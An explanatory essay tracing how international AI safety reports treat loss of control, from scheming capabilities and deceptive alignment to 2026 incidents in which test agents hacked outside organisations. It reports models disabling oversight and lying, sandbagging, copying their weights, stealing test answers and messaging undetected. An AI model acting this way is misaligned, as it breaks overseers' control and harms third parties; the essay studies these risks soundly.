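The second definition is stricter. The Interim Report mentions "an irreversible loss of control" as one possibility, which implies that people might recover from other cases. From 2025 onwards, a scenario counts only if there is no clear way to regain control. The second definition is also broader in one respect, since it covers any general-purpose AI system, not only agents. The International AI Safety Report cites no finding for either change, so both only change the wording, but the stricter wording can affect whether a real incident counts as loss of control.

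### Passive and active loss of control

The 2025 Report distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In passive scenarios, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them, because they trust the systems or because the decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to check. In active scenarios, the systems undermine oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown. A person may have instructed them to do so, or the behaviour may be unintended.

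The labels "passive" and "active" were new in the 2025 report, but the Interim Report had already covered most of the material. It had warned that economic pressure and over-reliance could lead people to entrust too much to AI, and had noted that some actors wanted to build uncontrolled agents. The rest of the 2025 section covered active scenarios, which researchers discuss more often, and listed passive ones among the gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues later covered some similar scenarios in a new section on human autonomy, under systemic risks.

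According to the 2025 Report, the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems will have control-undermining capabilities and whether they would use them.

### Ten capabilities and the o1 evaluations

The experts list ten capabilities that could, in some combination, let a system undermine human control. The Interim Report had a shorter list:

| Capability | What the system can do | On the 2024 list? |
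|---|---|---|
| Agent capabilities | Plan, delegate and use tools to reach goals independently | Yes |
| Deception | Systematically produce false beliefs in others | Case studies only |
| Scheming | Find ways to reach goals that involve evading oversight | No |
| Theory of mind | Infer people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | No |
| Situational awareness | Use information about itself and its circumstances | No |
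| Persuasion | Persuade people to act or to change their beliefs | Yes |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Create or maintain copies or variants of itself | Yes |
| AI development | Modify itself or build more capable AI | Yes |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Develop and use cyberweapons | Yes |
| General research and development | Do research and develop technology in many fields | No |

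The definitions cover only a system's behaviour and outputs, so a word like "scheming" doesn't imply that the system has a mind. Experts don't know which combinations of abilities would be enough for loss of control. A system with access to critical infrastructure would need fewer abilities than one under tight restrictions, and both would need more if safeguards improved.

The main new evidence came from tests of o1, a model OpenAI released in late 2024. Before the release, OpenAI ran or commissioned evaluations of all ten capabilities, which found rudimentary versions of several. One research organisation reported strong advances on theory-of-mind tasks and concluded that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple scheming. The 2025 Report therefore describes "modest" growth in relevant capabilities since May 2024.

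These results do not show how often o1 would scheme in ordinary use, because being able to scheme is different from tending to do it. Researchers also lacked widely accepted benchmarks for many of the capabilities and disagreed about how to interpret some results. The experts add that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems, which includes much of the evidence on o1.

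In the 2025 Report, the experts cannot rule out that AI systems will gain sufficient capabilities for loss of control within several years if AI progress is extremely rapid. If progress is slower, they consider this unlikely.

### Why a system might use these capabilities

Someone could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape control, but most discussions focus on misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers and users. The 2025 Report gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened a philosophy professor with blackmail, although nobody had intended it to. It then describes two causes of misalignment.

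Goal misspecification occurs when the objective or feedback that developers give a system does not match what they want. In one study, people with limited time rated an AI system's summaries and often missed errors, so the system earned good ratings for convincing but false summaries. As training went on, its summaries became less accurate and more persuasive, and many contained invented quotations that the raters believed.

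Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old location. It had learned to go there because doing so had always earned the reward.

A system with situational awareness could misgeneralise in a more worrying way, by learning to behave well only when it is observed. The experts compare this to a dog that is scolded for jumping on the sofa and then stays off it only while its owner is home. The system's behaviour would be a case of deceptive alignment, meaning misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears to behave well.

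The vocabulary is new in 2025, but the Interim Report had already described systems that "game" their objectives, such as chatbots that earn better ratings by agreeing with users. It had also said that capable systems might behave differently outside training. The 2025 Report added the coin experiment, but that study had been public for about three years by May 2024. The 2025 Report also acknowledges that there is little evidence that misgeneralisation is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

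Neither edition predicts whether control will become easier or harder as AI improves. More capable systems can find more ways to exploit flawed feedback, and people find it harder to judge work on complex tasks. But training with human feedback has made some systems less likely to produce offensive outputs, and AI can help people give more accurate feedback.

### The limits of the mathematics

Both editions also discuss mathematical models in which AI systems seek power. An overseer who can switch a system off can stop it from reaching any goal, even one as simple as fetching coffee. Avoiding shutdown is therefore useful for most goals, and so is accumulating resources.

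Real systems may be unlikely to resist shutdown even if most possible goals would lead them to. Suppose that 90 out of 100 possible goals would lead a capable system to resist. The probability that a trained system resists is 90 per cent only if training is equally likely to produce each goal. If developers can steer training towards the other ten, the probability could be far lower.

The Interim Report objects that most of the research assumes a randomly chosen goal, while developers can substantially influence an AI model's goals. It adds that some philosophers dispute whether all the predicted behaviours follow even from a random goal, and that more realistic evidence supports the prediction only weakly. The 2025 Report objects that some key mathematical models treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely. It also questions whether researchers understand what a "goal"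 is in a general-purpose AI model, or can observe one directly. The experts were about as cautious in January 2025 as in May 2024. The 2026 Report leaves the mathematical models out of its section on loss of control and relies mostly on experiments.

### From "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood"

Both early editions describe three groups of experts. One considers loss of control implausible, another considers it likely, and a middle group thinks it deserves attention because it would be so severe. In describing the middle group's view, the Interim Report calls the risk "low-likelihood" and the 2025 Report calls it "modest-likelihood".

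The 2025 Report's "modest" suggests a higher probability than the Interim Report's "low", but neither edition gives a number or cites a survey showing that experts had changed their minds. The 2025 Report also applies the judgement to the next several years, whereas the Interim Report sets no time limit. A risk is normally smaller over a shorter period, so read literally, the change means that the middle group had become considerably more worried. Without evidence of such a shift, it is safer to treat the change as one of wording. The 2026 Report no longer describes a middle group, only those who find the scenarios implausible and those who find them likely enough to merit attention.

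Human extinction also became more prominent. The 2025 Report states in its key information that some experts "give credence" to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. The Interim Report mentions only "high severity" in its key information and refers to "catastrophic harm to humans" in the body of the section. The word "extinction" appears there only in a quotation from a 2023 statement, in which several hundred AI researchers called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

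The Interim Report notes that the signatories of that statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 Report drops this qualification and lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign. It also mentions that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories. Both descriptions can be true, because people may sign a statement for reasons that it doesn't mention. But the later description makes the same statement look like stronger support for concern about this particular risk.

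The experts' judgement about existing systems barely changed. In 2024, they reported broad agreement that known systems posed "no significant loss of control risk", and in 2025 they wrote that existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control.

The evidence in the 2025 Report left room for scepticism about loss of control. Researchers had studied deceptive alignment mainly in artificial settings, and had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. Loss of control also need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

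People who are more worried start from the same evidence but give more weight to the trend. Relevant capabilities were growing, and in some experiments standard safety techniques could not easily detect or remove deceptive behaviour after it emerged. Competition may push companies and countries to accept larger risks. If progress is very fast and misalignment is hard to detect, waiting for clear proof could leave too little time to prepare. The two sides disagree mostly about how well small failures in today's systems predict the behaviour of much more capable ones.

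### Tests that models can recognise

The first Key Update, in October 2025, has a short section on monitoring and controllability. The section's main finding is that some models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, for example by deliberately underperforming. This makes it harder to predict what a model will do after release. The evidence came from a small number of mostly laboratory studies, and other research found that these abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in deployment. Developers can monitor a model's written reasoning, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

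The 2026 Report adds the deployment environment as a third factor, alongside capabilities and their use. A system can do more damage if it works with critical infrastructure, has many channels to the outside world, or has permission to run code and spend money. The 2025 Report had already noted that the capabilities needed for loss of control depend on the setting, so the change is mostly a reclassification.

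The experimental evidence, by contrast, had grown:

- Models that researchers told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it.
- Some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to new servers.

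During one test, OpenAI's model o3 produced written reasoning about whether to "purposely sabotage" its performance in order to get deployed. Evaluators have designed tests to detect and reduce such behaviour, but early results show they have not eliminated it.

AI agents had also improved, and could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But they still consistently failed at longer tasks, and could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting computing power.

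In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", although the o1 evaluations had already provided some evidence in 2024. Bengio and colleagues still repeated the earlier judgement that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They reasoned that a system would have to combine several abilities over long periods in real environments, whereas researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of these abilities in particular experiments.

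### The incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking abilities.

OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with some of their usual restrictions reduced (OpenAI, 2026). The models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. They also accessed four accounts on other services. Security staff at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems. According to Paubox, Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets. OpenAI deactivated the prototype and tightened its controls, which slowed its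 research. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

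In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its statement had not noticed anything.

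ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models, too, had "broken out" of isolation, but Anthropic used that phrase in its statement to describe OpenAI's models. Anthropic denies that its own models deliberately tried to escape and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The difference matters for loss of control because OpenAI's models overcame a barrier, while Anthropic's used a connection that people had left open.

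### Do the incidents count as loss of control?

None of the incidents meets the 2025 Report's definition of loss of control. The models acted outside their developers' control for a time, but the companies had a clear way to regain it by ending the tests, restricting the models and repairing the affected systems. The incidents also fall outside the 2024 definition, because people could still constrain the models once the harm was clear, and the 2026 definition, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. They fit the broader category of malfunctions, because nobody intended to harm an outside company. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also classes the Anthropic case as a malfunction.

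The incidents do not refute the 2024 and 2025 judgements about existing systems either, because these concerned much earlier models. But they bear on both questions in the 2025 Report. On capabilities, they show that AI agents can break into real companies' systems, whereas in January 2025 the experts had seen only modest progress towards such abilities. The OpenAI case is the stronger evidence on whether systems would use these capabilities against their developers' intentions. It resembles goal misspecification, because stealing the answers was a way to succeed at the test without doing what the testers wanted. OpenAI acknowledged in a later technical report that persistence, though valuable, "can amplify misalignment".

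In the Anthropic case, models mistook the real world for a test and did harm as a result. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. This complicates the worry about situational awareness, because researchers had feared that models would recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Sceptics can point out that the companies had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and that the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. OpenAI also reports that its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face incident. Both companies regained control, and there is no evidence that any model pursued a lasting goal of its own.

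One worrying interpretation is that monitoring failed where developers had most reason to expect trouble. Anthropic found its incidents only when it searched old records, up to three months after the first one occurred. OpenAI's agents had also left each other messages undetected for months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*. These delays weaken the argument, attributed to some sceptics in the 2026 Report, that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour.

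The UN scientific panel's preliminary report came out three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so it could not reflect these findings. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.
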